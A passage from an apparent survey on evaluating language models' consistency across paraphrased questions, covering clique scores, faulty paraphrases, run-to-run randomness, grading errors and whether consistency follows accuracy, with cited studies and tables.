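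Majority voting applies a similar threshold to cliques, since it comes close to requiring success on half the members. It removes most of the apparent latent knowledge. Qwen-3 4B's score on TruthfulQA falls from 63.0% to 37.8%, and GPT-4.1's falls from 85.7% to 75.1%, slightly below its accuracy on the original wording. Most of the questions that these models get right only after rewording are therefore ones they usually get wrong.

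In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions in 30 wordings each, and also varied the instructions and decoding settings. They call a confident error a "semantic illusion" if the model answers correctly under at least one variant, and a "confabulation" if it never does. With ten paraphrases per question, 62% of the errors were semantic illusions and 36% were confabulations. In the remaining 2%, the model never answered correctly but expressed uncertainty at least once.

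For many of the semantic illusions, only a few wordings worked. The median share was 17% for Gemma and 13% for Llama, or about five and four wordings out of 30. The categories also depend on how many wordings are tested, because an extra wording can turn a confabulation into a semantic illusion but not the reverse. However, Kim and colleagues found that ten paraphrases gave much the same labels as 30.

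The categories helped predict which errors were easy to fix. Seven methods for handling hallucinations, which were given only the original wording, corrected on average 29.5% of the semantic illusions they detected and 3.9% of the confabulations. Kim and colleagues also checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more probable by giving hints. These results suggest that a single success often reflects something the model has learned. But an error on a question with only two plausible answers is also easy to fix by luck, so the results don't show how much of the any-correct rate comes from knowledge.

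The any-correct rate ignores how often the model gave each wrong answer. A fairer test would give wrong answers as many chances as the right one. For multiple-choice questions, *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) paraphrases every answer option, right or wrong, and scores each option by the wording to which the model assigns the highest probability. The right answer therefore wins only if its most probable wording beats the most probable wording of every alternative.

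### Model size, written reasoning and self-paraphrasing

Faghih and colleagues tested six sizes of Qwen-3 with and without long written reasoning before the answer. Averaged over the four benchmarks, larger models had lower mismatch rates, and reasoning lowered them further. However, the results for SimpleQA and GSM8K differed greatly.

| Qwen-3 size | SimpleQA mismatch, without reasoning | SimpleQA mismatch, with reasoning | GSM8K mismatch, without reasoning | GSM8K mismatch, with reasoning |
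|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 9.1% | 28.4% | 17.7% | 12.5% |
| 1.7B | 21.8% | 13.7% | 11.4% | 7.2% |
| 4B | 20.3% | 18.8% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| 8B | 16.3% | 20.2% | 4.8% | 2.8% |
| 14B | 16.3% | 19.2% | 3.3% | 3.1% |
| 32B | 15.0% | 20.5% | 4.1% | 3.1% |

Reasoning made every model more consistent on GSM8K but made four of the six less consistent on SimpleQA. That is plausible, since a model can work out the answer to a math problem but can't derive an obscure date it never learned. The comparison is rough because the SimpleQA results with reasoning cover fewer questions.

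The smallest model has the lowest mismatch rate on SimpleQA without reasoning, but only because it declined to answer 90% of the original questions. It got none right. With reasoning, it attempted most of them and got 0.7% right.

Small models also vary more in their wrong answers. For Qwen-3 0.6B on GSM8K without reasoning, the chance that two randomly drawn members of a clique differ in correctness is 0.23. If different wrong numbers also count as a disagreement, the chance rises to 0.42. For GPT-4.1 it rises only from 0.08 to 0.10.

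Faghih and colleagues then tried to use the any-correct gap to improve answers. In self-paraphrasing, the model writes several paraphrases of the question and gives one final answer with all of them in view. On a subset of SimpleQA, this raised the share of correct answers for six of seven models. Faghih and colleagues present the gain as partial recovery of latent knowledge, but the wrong answers suggest another explanation.

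| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2% → 12.3% | 39.5% → 68.2% | 51.3% → 19.4% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7% → 4.0% | 48.3% → 76.3% | 49.0% → 19.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4% → 41.8% | 50.0% → 50.2% | 10.6% → 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9% → 18.4% | 25.5% → 18.9% | 53.6% → 62.7% |

With the self-paraphrasing prompt, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about nine wrong answers for every additional correct one. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%. It mostly stopped declining to answer, although the prompt told it to say when it didn't know. Only GPT-4.1 clearly benefited, with 2.4 points more correct answers and almost no more wrong ones. GPT-4o became more cautious, giving fewer correct answers and fewer wrong ones.

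### Evidence from newer models

Later tests suggest that recent models handle simple rewording better, but few of these tests use strict cliques. Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four reformulations of each for *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*. GPT-5.4 mini answered 98.9% of the original questions correctly, but it got all five versions right for only 60.3%. The groups are not cliques, because one reformulation reverses the correct answer and others change the logical form, for example from "If it is raining, then the ground is wet" to "If the ground is not wet, then it is not raining".

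The reformulation closest to an ordinary paraphrase makes a change such as putting the sentence in the passive voice. GPT-5.4 mini was right on both the original and this version 98.7% of the time, compared with 84.6% for double negatives and 72.4% for reversed conditionals. Its failures therefore come mainly from difficulty with logic and negation, and are weak evidence of sensitivity to wording.

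More reasoning had mixed effects here too. It raised GPT-5.4 mini's rate for all five versions from 60.3% to 85.4%, but the larger GPT-5.4 stayed at 86.6%. GPT-5.4 rose from 50% to 94% on nested negation but fell from 92% to 20% on questions about "all" and "some". Gu and Chen attributed the drop to excessive caution. The model answered "Cannot be determined" on 119 of 250 such questions and was wrong each time.

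Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another small model, Qwen2.5-3B, answer incorrectly. These paraphrases are closer to attacks than to clique members, although nobody tuned them against GPT-5. On SimpleQuestions, a set of factual questions, GPT-5 got at least one of five paraphrases wrong for 26.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly. On TruthfulQA, the figure was 14.6%. For DeepSeek-R1, an older reasoning model, the figures were 50.3% and 55.2%. Because the study left out questions that the model first got wrong, it measured losses but not gains, so it can't show whether gains offset losses in GPT-5's accuracy.

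For models from late 2026, the closest evidence comes from repeated runs on the same text. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 tried to identify the author of each of 1,240 Reddit comments in five separate runs. Its accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%, but it was right in all five runs for 25.0% of the comments and in at least one run for 36.8%. Stable accuracy can therefore hide changing answers in a current model too, even when the input is not reworded.

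### Open-ended requests

Most requests to a chatbot have no single correct answer, so a tester has to score the quality of the response. In 2024, Cao and colleagues scored seven models this way on RobustAlpacaEval, their benchmark of paraphrased everyday instructions. Each model's average win rate against GPT-4 Turbo was 32 to 54 points higher on the best wordings than on the worst. These gaps probably overstate the effect of wording, because the highest and lowest of eleven scores also reflect any noise in the judge's ratings.

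The larger Llama 2 models won more often but were not more consistent. The average win rate rose from 19.5% with 7 billion parameters to 24.0% with 13 billion and 29.2% with 70 billion, while the gap between the best and worst wordings was 38, 47 and 45 points respectively. This appears to conflict with the GSM8K results, where larger models were more stable. But the small models may have been more consistent only because their responses usually lost, since win rates close to zero leave little room for variation.

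Cao and colleagues also looked for requests that were sensitive to wording in every model, but found little overlap between models. On average, less than a fifth of the requests that were sensitive in at least one of two models were sensitive in both. A tester therefore can't use one model to find the requests that will be sensitive in another.

Newer results for open-ended tasks are mixed. *AlienBench* (2026) asks models to describe a creature from another planet and scores how unusual it is. Across six wordings of the prompt, the average score ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 for Claude Opus 5.5 and from 3.20 to 5.40 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Both models scored highest when the prompt asked for an "organism". An organism need not be an animal, so the wordings are not strictly equivalent, and the difference in scores may be a reasonable response to the prompt.

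*Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) found high consistency on 15 questions about H5N1 bird flu. Both models' answers kept the same central meaning across 30 runs of each prompt and five reformulations of each question. The sample is small, and the score measures similarity of meaning, not correctness. Answers with the same central meaning can still differ on a detail that matters to the reader.

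### Medical questions

In medicine, a change of wording could alter a diagnosis. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (Alkaeed, Qayyum and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 multiple-choice questions from two medical benchmarks, MedQA and DiagnosisQA. GPT-4o mini rewrote each question in ten ways, such as expanding abbreviations or replacing clinical terms with everyday ones. Each rewrite had to pass checks by at least two of three entailment models. Two judge models and a clinician then reviewed the rewrites that passed, and the clinician made the final decision on any the judges rejected. Of the 2,000 rewrites, 1,761 were kept.

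Alkaeed and colleagues tested 16 models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, nine of them adapted to medicine. They took the option with the highest probability as the model's answer, so random sampling did not affect the results. On average, a rewrite changed a model's answer 7% to 17% of the time. But 15% to 37% of the cliques had both right and wrong answers, because a clique has about nine rewrites and only one has to switch the answer between right and wrong.

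Qwen2.5 1.5B had the fewest mixed cliques on MedQA, at 15%, but it was also one of the least accurate models. Its accuracy was 29%, not far above the 20% expected from guessing among five options. Qwen3 8B Biomedical had the highest accuracy, at 72%, but also the most mixed cliques, at 37%. A hospital that chose a model by stability or accuracy alone would have picked one that did poorly on the other measure.

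Medical training did not reliably make answers more stable. The models' confidence changed little between wordings even when the answer changed, so it did not indicate which answers were unstable. Recasting the question caused the most changes in answers, and translating clinical language into everyday language was also among the more disruptive rewrites.

These percentages may be lower for the same models at full precision. Alkaeed and colleagues compressed the models to save memory, and for Llama 3.1 8B on DiagnosisQA this raised the share of mixed cliques from 12% to 20%. All 16 models are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots.

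*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) found the same cancelling pattern in four systems that answer questions about images of tissue samples. Paraphrasing the questions changed 8% to 23% of the answers but had no detectable effect on accuracy.

Flips don't always cancel out, however. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) gave 11 models the same clinical facts in a clinician's words and in a patient's. In a case of frontotemporal dementia, the clinical version includes the phrase "no hallucinations", and eight models chose Pick's disease, a form of that condition. In another version, the patient says, "I do not see phantoms or spirits that are not there", and eight models chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations. Because most models made the same mistake, average accuracy would reveal the problem if the benchmark included patients' own words.

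Telling a model to ignore the patient's way of speaking sometimes helped little, but the same model reasoned better from its own restatement of the account in a clinician's words. Self-paraphrasing also has a model reword the input before it answers, but it adds more versions instead of replacing the wording that caused the error.

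## What besides wording can lower a clique score?

A clique score falls when a system gets different marks on inputs that should be equivalent. Sensitivity to wording can cause this, but so can a paraphrase that changes the question, a system that answers the same wording differently from run to run, or a grader that marks equally good answers differently. These problems especially affect the all-correct rate, because one answer marked wrong fails the whole clique, and larger cliques have more chances for that to happen.

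### Paraphrases that change the question

If a share *q* of paraphrases is faulty and the faults are independent, a clique with *k* paraphrases contains at least one faulty paraphrase with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

| Faulty paraphrases | 3 per clique | 5 per clique | 8 per clique |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 8% |
| 3% | 9% | 14% | 22% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 57% |

ROBUST has about three paraphrases per clique, so about 27% of its cliques would contain a mistake in the worst case its 90% acceptance rule allows.

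A faulty paraphrase can lower a clique score by changing the right answer. If "at least five" becomes "more than five", the answer may no longer match the key. Changing Sam's apples to Tom's in a word problem also breaks equivalence, but the sum stays the same. When the answer does change, a system that answers the new question correctly is marked wrong, while a system that would have failed anyway loses nothing, so these faults lower the scores of strong systems most. If 3% of paraphrases change the answer and each clique has five paraphrases, a perfect system has an all-correct rate of only 86%.

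GPT-4.1 gave mixed answers in about a quarter of the GSM8K cliques, and faulty paraphrases could in principle explain all of them. Human reviewers disagreed with Faghih and colleagues' automatic verdicts on 7.6% of the GSM8K pairs they checked. If all of those were bad paraphrases that the filters had let through, about half of the cliques would contain at least one, since each question has an average of 8.4 paraphrases.

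Faghih and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a second judge model and keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. This raised agreement with the human reviewers to about 97.7%. The table shows how this affected the mismatch rate between the original wording and the majority label.

| | GPT-4.1 mini as the only judge | GPT-5.4 mini added | GPT-5 added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrases per question | 8.4 | 4.4 | 7.3 |
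| GPT-4.1 | 3.1% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.7% | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4o | 2.9% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 12.7% | 11.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.7% | 12.6% | 13.1% |

Faghih and colleagues conclude that loose paraphrases don't explain the instability. This is convincing for the two weaker models, whose rates hardly changed with GPT-5 as an added judge. But for the three GPT-4 models, adding GPT-5 removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatches. That is only about 8 to 13 questions per model, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. The effect on the all-correct rate is probably larger, because one bad paraphrase rarely changes a majority vote but can be enough to make a clique fail.

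The choice of score can limit the damage from a bad paraphrase. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, defines two flip rates. If one of four paraphrases changes the answer, the question counts as 100% flipped in the question-level rate and 25% flipped in the pair-level rate. A tester who doubts the paraphrases should prefer the pair-level rate.

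### Ways of checking equivalence

The easiest way to check whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning is to apply a fixed rule. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026) uses a list of wording changes that alter the scope or strength of a survey question, such as "everyone" for "citizens" or "necessary" for "should". Applying the list removed 19 of 108 pairs of originals and paraphrases. This kind of rule is easy to repeat, and a tester can set it before seeing any results, but it catches only the changes on the list.

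For math problems, a program can compare the numbers in each paraphrase with those in the original, as *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* (2026) does. The same audit also found duplicate paraphrases, which make a system look more consistent than it is. A model had written two rewordings of each of 200 questions, and for 138 questions the two were the same, so those cliques had fewer distinct members than intended.

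Entailment models compare meaning, but they are trained mostly on statements. Questions assert nothing, so it is less clear what an entailment label means for a pair of them. A judge model can follow a definition written for questions, though judges differ in how strictly they apply it. Of the GSM8K paraphrases that had passed the original checks, GPT-5 rejected about one in seven and GPT-5.4 mini about half. Judges may also make the same errors as the paraphraser. In Faghih and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4.1 mini both wrote and judged the paraphrases, and a model that misreads a question while rewriting it may misread it again while checking.

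Human judgments are the usual standard for testing the automatic methods, but they depend on what people are asked. Faghih and colleagues' reviewers decided whether two questions "ask the exact same thing". *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) used a looser criterion. It altered questions from eight benchmarks with typos, stray spaces, added text and paraphrases, and accepted any change that kept the expected answer the same and removed nothing needed to find it. A judge model checked samples of every kind of change, and three experts also checked the kinds most likely to do harm, such as deleted words. Of the judged cases, 99.8% passed. At that rate, only about 2% of cliques with ten variants would contain a fault. The looser criterion is enough for scoring correctness, because the same answer stays correct after the change, but it is not enough for comparing free-text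 outputs, which may reasonably reflect the change.

Testers can also look for faults after the test by reading the members that several strong systems failed. Cao and colleagues found that models rarely have the same worst wording, so a wording that all of them fail is suspect. Shared failure doesn't prove a fault, though, since eight of the 11 models in *Same Illness, Different Voice* made the same mistake on one patient's account.

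### Different answers to the same wording

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At temperature 0 its output should be deterministic, but rounding errors vary slightly with the order of the calculations, and a tiny difference can decide between two almost equally probable words. *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings* (2024) found that accuracy varied over 20 identical runs at temperature 0. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, cites standard deviations of up to nine points from this cause.

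Some models don't let users set the temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 is one of them, and reports three runs of the same experiment, in which GPT-5 wrote test cases for software requirements. Its success rate was close to 96% every time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 requirements.

Some models' answers are much more random than others'. In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), 14 models each answered 294 queries twice, and 5.4% of the 4,116 results flipped between runs. Gemini 3.7 Flash had no flips and DeepSeek V4 Flash had 32, though a change of configuration may account for some of them. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) had models predict 340 people's survey answers ten times each. On a scale where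 1 is perfect repeatability, GPT-5.4 mini scored 0.60 on one survey item and 0.77 on the other, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash scored about 0.97 or more on both.

A flip rate of 5.4% between two runs has a larger effect on a clique, which gives the system more chances to flip. Ten identical runs would produce both right and wrong answers on about 11% to 24% of the questions. The figure would be 11% if the flips all came from a few questions on which the system is as likely to be right as wrong, and 24% if every question carried the same small risk of a flip. A tester who had used ten paraphrases could easily mistake this variation for sensitivity to wording.

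### The repeated-run control

To rule out randomness, the tester asks one wording as many times as the clique has members and computes the same clique score from the repeats. If ten paraphrases give mixed results on 30% of questions and ten repeats of the original give mixed results on 20%, only the 10-point difference is evidence that wording matters. The number of repeats has to match the clique size because all-correct and any-correct rates depend on it. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) calls consistency across repeats of one prompt "test-retest reliability" and consistency across equivalent prompts "parallel-forms reliability", terms borrowed from human testing.

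Repeating only the original wording can mislead if the model has memorized it and answers it more steadily than any paraphrase. A better design runs every wording several times. With θᵢⱼ for the chance of a correct answer to wording *j* of question *i*, and *p* for the average, the total variance of right-or-wrong scores splits into three parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = variance between questions + average variance between wordings of a question + average of θᵢⱼ(1 − θᵢⱼ).

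The last part is the variance between runs of one wording. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits variance between questions and runs in a similar way, but without the middle part. If the tester runs each wording only once, the last two parts merge into the variance within cliques. A system with a 75% chance of success on each of four wordings then looks the same as one that always fails on one wording and always succeeds on the other three. Both have an expected within-clique variance of 0.1875, but wording causes none of it in the first system and all of it in the second.

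Romanou and colleagues ran each variant only once, so they acknowledge that their estimate of the variance due to prompts is an upper limit. That estimate is about half of the variance in correctness for most of their open-weight models and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. Much of this variance also has little to do with wording. Averaged over six benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 lost 6.5 points of accuracy on the most harmful word-level change, such as typos or extra spaces, but only 0.4 points on the most harmful type of paraphrase. GPT-5, which ran with minimal reasoning, lost 9.3 and 5.7 points respectively.

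### Studies that separate wording from randomness

In *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks*, Chen, Qian and colleagues (2026) gave three models 150 tasks that each required a correctly written call to a software tool. They ran each task ten times at temperature 0, and five times with each of four variants of the request. Accuracy was nearly the same across variants, but different tasks passed. Chen and colleagues report that variation between wordings was 11 to 58 times as large as variation between reruns.

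That comparison mixes two scales. The rerun figure is the standard deviation of a score averaged over 150 tasks, while the wording figure is for single tasks, where the standard deviation is naturally much larger. An appendix also gives the rerun figures for single tasks. Squaring them gives roughly the share of tasks on which two runs differ in correctness.

| Model | Two runs of the same request | Two variants of the request |
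|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.1% | 2.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 1.2% | 3.4% |

In a like-for-like comparison, wording has a considerable effect on two of the models and no measurable effect on Llama 3.3 70B. The variants also changed the wording very little. One only removed extra spaces, and the others added a label or a general instruction around an unchanged request.

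Recommendations leave a model more freedom than tool calls do. Jack, Lehman and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Brittleness in Production Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Recommendation*, asked GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, both with web search, to recommend products such as customer-management software (CRM). They measured overlap as the number of brands two answers share divided by the number in either answer. Repeated answers to the same prompt had an average overlap of 0.50 to 0.61, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. For light rewordings, such as "best CRM" and "top CRM", the overlap was 0.288 (95% confidence interval 0.215 to 0.361).

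Repeating the same prompt already produces 55% to 70% of the gap between 0.288 and a perfect overlap of 1. Without that control, a tester might blame wording for the whole gap. The rest is still substantial, but wording may not explain all of it, because the repeats used a separate set of 50 prompts and some of the light rewordings aren't equivalent. For example, "compare top CRMs" calls for several brands, while "recommend a CRM" can be answered with one. Jack and colleagues also work for a marketing firm, and they criticize tools that track how often chatbots mention a brand.

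The balance between prompt effects and run-to-run variation also depends on what the tester measures. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) split the variance in models' creative output by prompt, model and repeated run. Prompts accounted for 36% of the variance in originality, and repeated runs for 11%. For fluency (the number of ideas), prompts accounted for 4% and repeated runs for 34%. The prompts were not strict paraphrases, so the figures for prompts probably overstate the effect of wording alone.

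The same logic applies to other changes to a prompt. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. Paraphrasing a single sentence changed 14.1% of the answers. The difference between the two rates could be chance, so the 14.9% alone isn't good evidence of gender bias. Yang and colleagues treat paraphrases as the main baseline and repeated runs of an unchanged prompt as an additional one. Testers can use the paraphrases to check whether a change in content matters more than a change in wording, and the repeats to check whether wording matters at all.

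### Errors in grading

A grader can create apparent flips even if the system gives the same answer every time. A common measure for NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, counts the words an answer shares with the key. It gives "Fifty years" half credit if the key has "50 years". A model that writes the number in words for one prompt and in digits for another therefore gets different scores for the same answer.

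*Flaw or Artifact?* tests how much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from rigid scoring of this kind. It covers seven models, including Gemma 2, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each. The templates change the instructions around a question and leave the question itself alone. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy under rigid scoring ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a judge model compared the written answers with the key, the standard deviation was 0.5 points. (The paper gives the new range as 17 points, but 12 scores with so small a standard deviation can't be that far apart, so it probably means 1.7.)

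The two methods differ in what they grade as well as in the grader. The rigid method checks which option the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the prompt, regardless of what the model would write. Some templates ask for a full sentence, such as "I have chosen option [choice]". A model that is about to write that sentence assigns little probability to a bare option, so the comparison between options may be close to noise. Letting the model write its answer removes this problem even before the judge grades it.

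Good grading doesn't require a judge model. On the MATH benchmark, a program that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equal gave about as little variation as the judge. The improvement isn't limited to newer models either. For Llama 2 7B, from 2023, the judge reduced the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 and raised average accuracy from 37% to 56%, which suggests that rigid scoring had missed about a third of the model's correct answers.

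Judge models make errors of their own. *JudgeSense* (2026) compares how often judges agree with themselves when their instructions are reworded and when the same instructions are repeated. Rewording lowered agreement on all four tasks, by 0.03 for relevance and by 0.18 for coherence. *JudgeSense* also found that random decoding can hide this effect, because it lowers agreement between repeats, leaving less room for a further fall.

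The choice of judge can affect scores more than the wording of its instructions. Messing had three judge models rate the safety of 141 responses, and differences between the judges accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the estimated average rating. The wording of the judges' prompt accounted for less than 0.5% on its own, and for another 12.4% because it affected the judges differently. Using the same judge and instructions for the whole clique removes these differences, but the judge can still grade two equivalent outputs differently. To find such cases, a tester can have another judge grade the same outputs and read those on which the judges disagree.

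### Stable averages and unstable questions

*Flaw or Artifact?* concludes that sensitivity to prompts may come more from how models are evaluated than from a flaw in the models. Its human check supports a less reassuring view of individual questions. Three students marked the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates, and the 12 answers to each question form a clique, at least approximately.

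| Benchmark | Model | Questions with the same mark under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma 2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma 2 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma 2 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 66% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1 mini | 68% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1 mini | 88% |
| All six | | 73% |

These figures mean that 27% of the questions received both right and wrong answers, as did nearly half of those in GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. The paper still presents the figures as evidence that templates have minimal impact.

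Both readings can be true because flips in opposite directions cancel in the average. On ARC-Challenge, 14% of the questions in the human check had mixed marks. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and on 140 of them each template has a separate 50% chance of getting a right answer. The number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √(140 × 0.25) = 5.9, or 0.6 percentage points of accuracy, which is close to the 0.5 points measured with the judge model for Gemma 2. One would therefore expect a very small standard deviation across templates even if one question in seven flips.

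The same caution applies to Messing's results for MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. Accuracy stayed between 83.9% and 85.3% across four wordings, and wording explained only 2.7% of the variance in the estimated average. These figures show that the average was stable, but not how often the answer to a given question changed.

The human check also includes Fleiss' kappa, a measure that takes individual questions into account. It compares agreement with the level expected by chance. For right-or-wrong marks, it equals 1 minus the share of the variance that lies within cliques, after correcting for clique size. Kappa was 0.81 for all the questions together and 0.67 for GPQA Diamond, so differences within cliques made up about 19% of the variance in correctness overall and 33% on GPQA Diamond. Most of the variance came from some questions being harder than others, but the share within cliques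 is too large to call minimal.

Some of the 27% may still be grading error. With 12 answers per question, a grader who independently mismarks 1% of answers would give mixed marks to 11% of the questions that deserved uniform ones. The students agreed less on NarrativeQA than on any other benchmark, so its 66% is the least certain figure. Some templates also differ in more than wording. The MATH templates come with different worked examples, and a few differ only in those examples.

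### The wording of the answer options

A clique of reworded multiple-choice questions usually leaves the wording of the answer options unchanged. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* shows that this wording can matter a great deal when a program scores each option by the probability the model assigns to its text. Replacing only the correct option with its most probable paraphrase raised accuracy on ARC by about 8 points for a model with 1 billion parameters and about 14 points for larger ones. (The paper's introduction gives 5 to 8 points.) Paraphrasing only the wrong options lowered accuracy by 12 or 13 points. The models tended to score short, standard terms higher, such as "Streak test" over "Drag an edge of the mineral across a tile".

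To separate phrasing from knowledge, the researchers trained one small model on English text and another on the same text translated into Spanish and back. On ARC-Easy, the first model scored 2.3 points higher under standard scoring but only 0.1 points higher under ParaEval, the paper's method of scoring every option by its most probable paraphrase. On HellaSwag, a test of plausible endings, the first model led by 4.4 points under standard scoring but trailed by 1.3 under ParaEval.

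The comparison assumes that translation changed only the wording. Translation may also have blurred some facts, which would give the first model a real advantage, and the reversal on HellaSwag suggests that ParaEval doesn't isolate knowledge perfectly. Still, a model can fail a multiple-choice clique because the correct option uses unfamiliar words, no matter how the tester words the question. Paraphrasing all the options, or having the model write its own answer, would show whether that is the cause.

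## Do clique scores change which system looks best, or do they follow accuracy?

Published evidence is mixed on whether the most accurate system is also the most consistent, partly because some studies pool easy and hard tasks while others compare systems on a single task. Testing a system on ten wordings of each question costs about ten times as much as testing it on one. Someone who only wants to choose between systems can skip the extra wordings if the most accurate system is nearly always the most consistent.

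### The case that consistency follows accuracy

In *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*, Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) argue that models become consistent on a task once they master it. They tested nine open-weight models on 100 items from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where a model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and the hardest was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. They ran every item under 24 configurations, combining two prompt templates, two or four worked examples, two temperatures and three noise conditions (none, odd characters in place of spaces, or random strings around the prompt). An item counted as consistent only if all 24 outputs matched, whether or not they were right.

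Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in consistency across models and datasets, and each extra point of accuracy came with about one extra point of consistency. On IMDB, all nine models scored 95% to 97% on accuracy but 81% to 94% on consistency. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that consistency will improve by itself as models master more tasks, so it may deserve less separate study.

This relationship is partly automatic, since a system that is nearly always right must nearly always give the same answer. The study therefore compares each result with a "random baseline", the independence baseline for 24 members, *p*²⁴.

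| Average accuracy | Independence baseline for 24 members |
|---|---|
| 97% | 48% |
| 92% | 14% |
| 80% | 0.5% |

The models scored far above the baseline on every dataset. The baseline was 33% to 54% on IMDB and close to zero on the four hardest datasets.

But almost any system would beat this baseline, because errors cluster on hard questions. The baseline also leaves out matching wrong answers, which the consistency score includes. The comparison therefore shows that independent errors alone don't explain the link between consistency and accuracy, but it doesn't show that the models are unusually robust.

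The experiment also involved little rewording. The two templates changed the text around a question but not the question itself, so most of the variation came from noise, worked examples and temperature. Each configuration ran once at a temperature of 0.2 or 0.6, so some disagreements may have come from random sampling. The template had no statistically significant effect on average accuracy in any dataset, but answers that changed from right to wrong could have been offset by others that changed from wrong to right.

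*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on reworded questions. GPT-4o mini wrote five paraphrases of each of about 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks. To imitate ordinary use, the researchers picked a random wording for every question, computed each model's accuracy, and repeated this 1,000 times. Most models were less accurate than on the original wordings (28 of the 34 on MMLU, for example).

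The order of the models hardly changed, however. Lunardi and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It was above 0.9 on every benchmark, so fewer than 5% of pairs changed places, leaving ties aside. The models' average accuracy ranged from 24% to 87%, which makes a stable order more likely. The result also concerns average accuracy on other wordings, so it doesn't show that an all-correct rate would rank the models the same way.

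### Exceptions in the same studies

Two of the models that Ashury-Tahan and colleagues tested, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, were only a point apart in accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions. Yet the larger model was consistent on 78% of the items and the smaller on 56%. On MMLU, a 6-point gap in accuracy came with a 40-point gap in consistency.

The smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, is the unusual one. On BoolQ, it was more accurate than Llama 4 Scout (about 94% versus 88%) but 19 points less consistent. The published gaps over the baseline imply that Scout's consistency was about 75% and that the nine models averaged about 78%. A 19-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 100 items. But it may not reflect a difference in understanding, because the study compared outputs as strings, ignoring only capitalization and surrounding spaces. If a model sometimes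 added a word to its answer, that would count as a disagreement.

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also reanalyzed results from ToRR, a benchmark of questions about tables. ToRR defines robustness as 1 minus the average spread between a system's best and worst score on an item. The results for 14 models on two of its datasets look very different:

| Dataset | Range of accuracy or F1 | Range of robustness | Correlation between the two |
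|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions | 62% to 92% | 29% to 80% | 0.98 |
| FinQA | 4% to 47% | 47% to 63% | −0.11 |

On FinQA, a set of financial questions, the least accurate model, Llama 3.1 8B, was also the most robust. Its accuracy was 4%, and its robustness was 63% because a model that almost always fails has little room to vary. Without it, the correlation between accuracy and robustness, computed from the published scores, would be 0.61. Even on WikiTableQuestions, models with similar accuracy could differ in robustness. Qwen2 72B and Claude 3.5 Haiku had accuracies of 86% and 85%, but their robustness was 75% and 61%.

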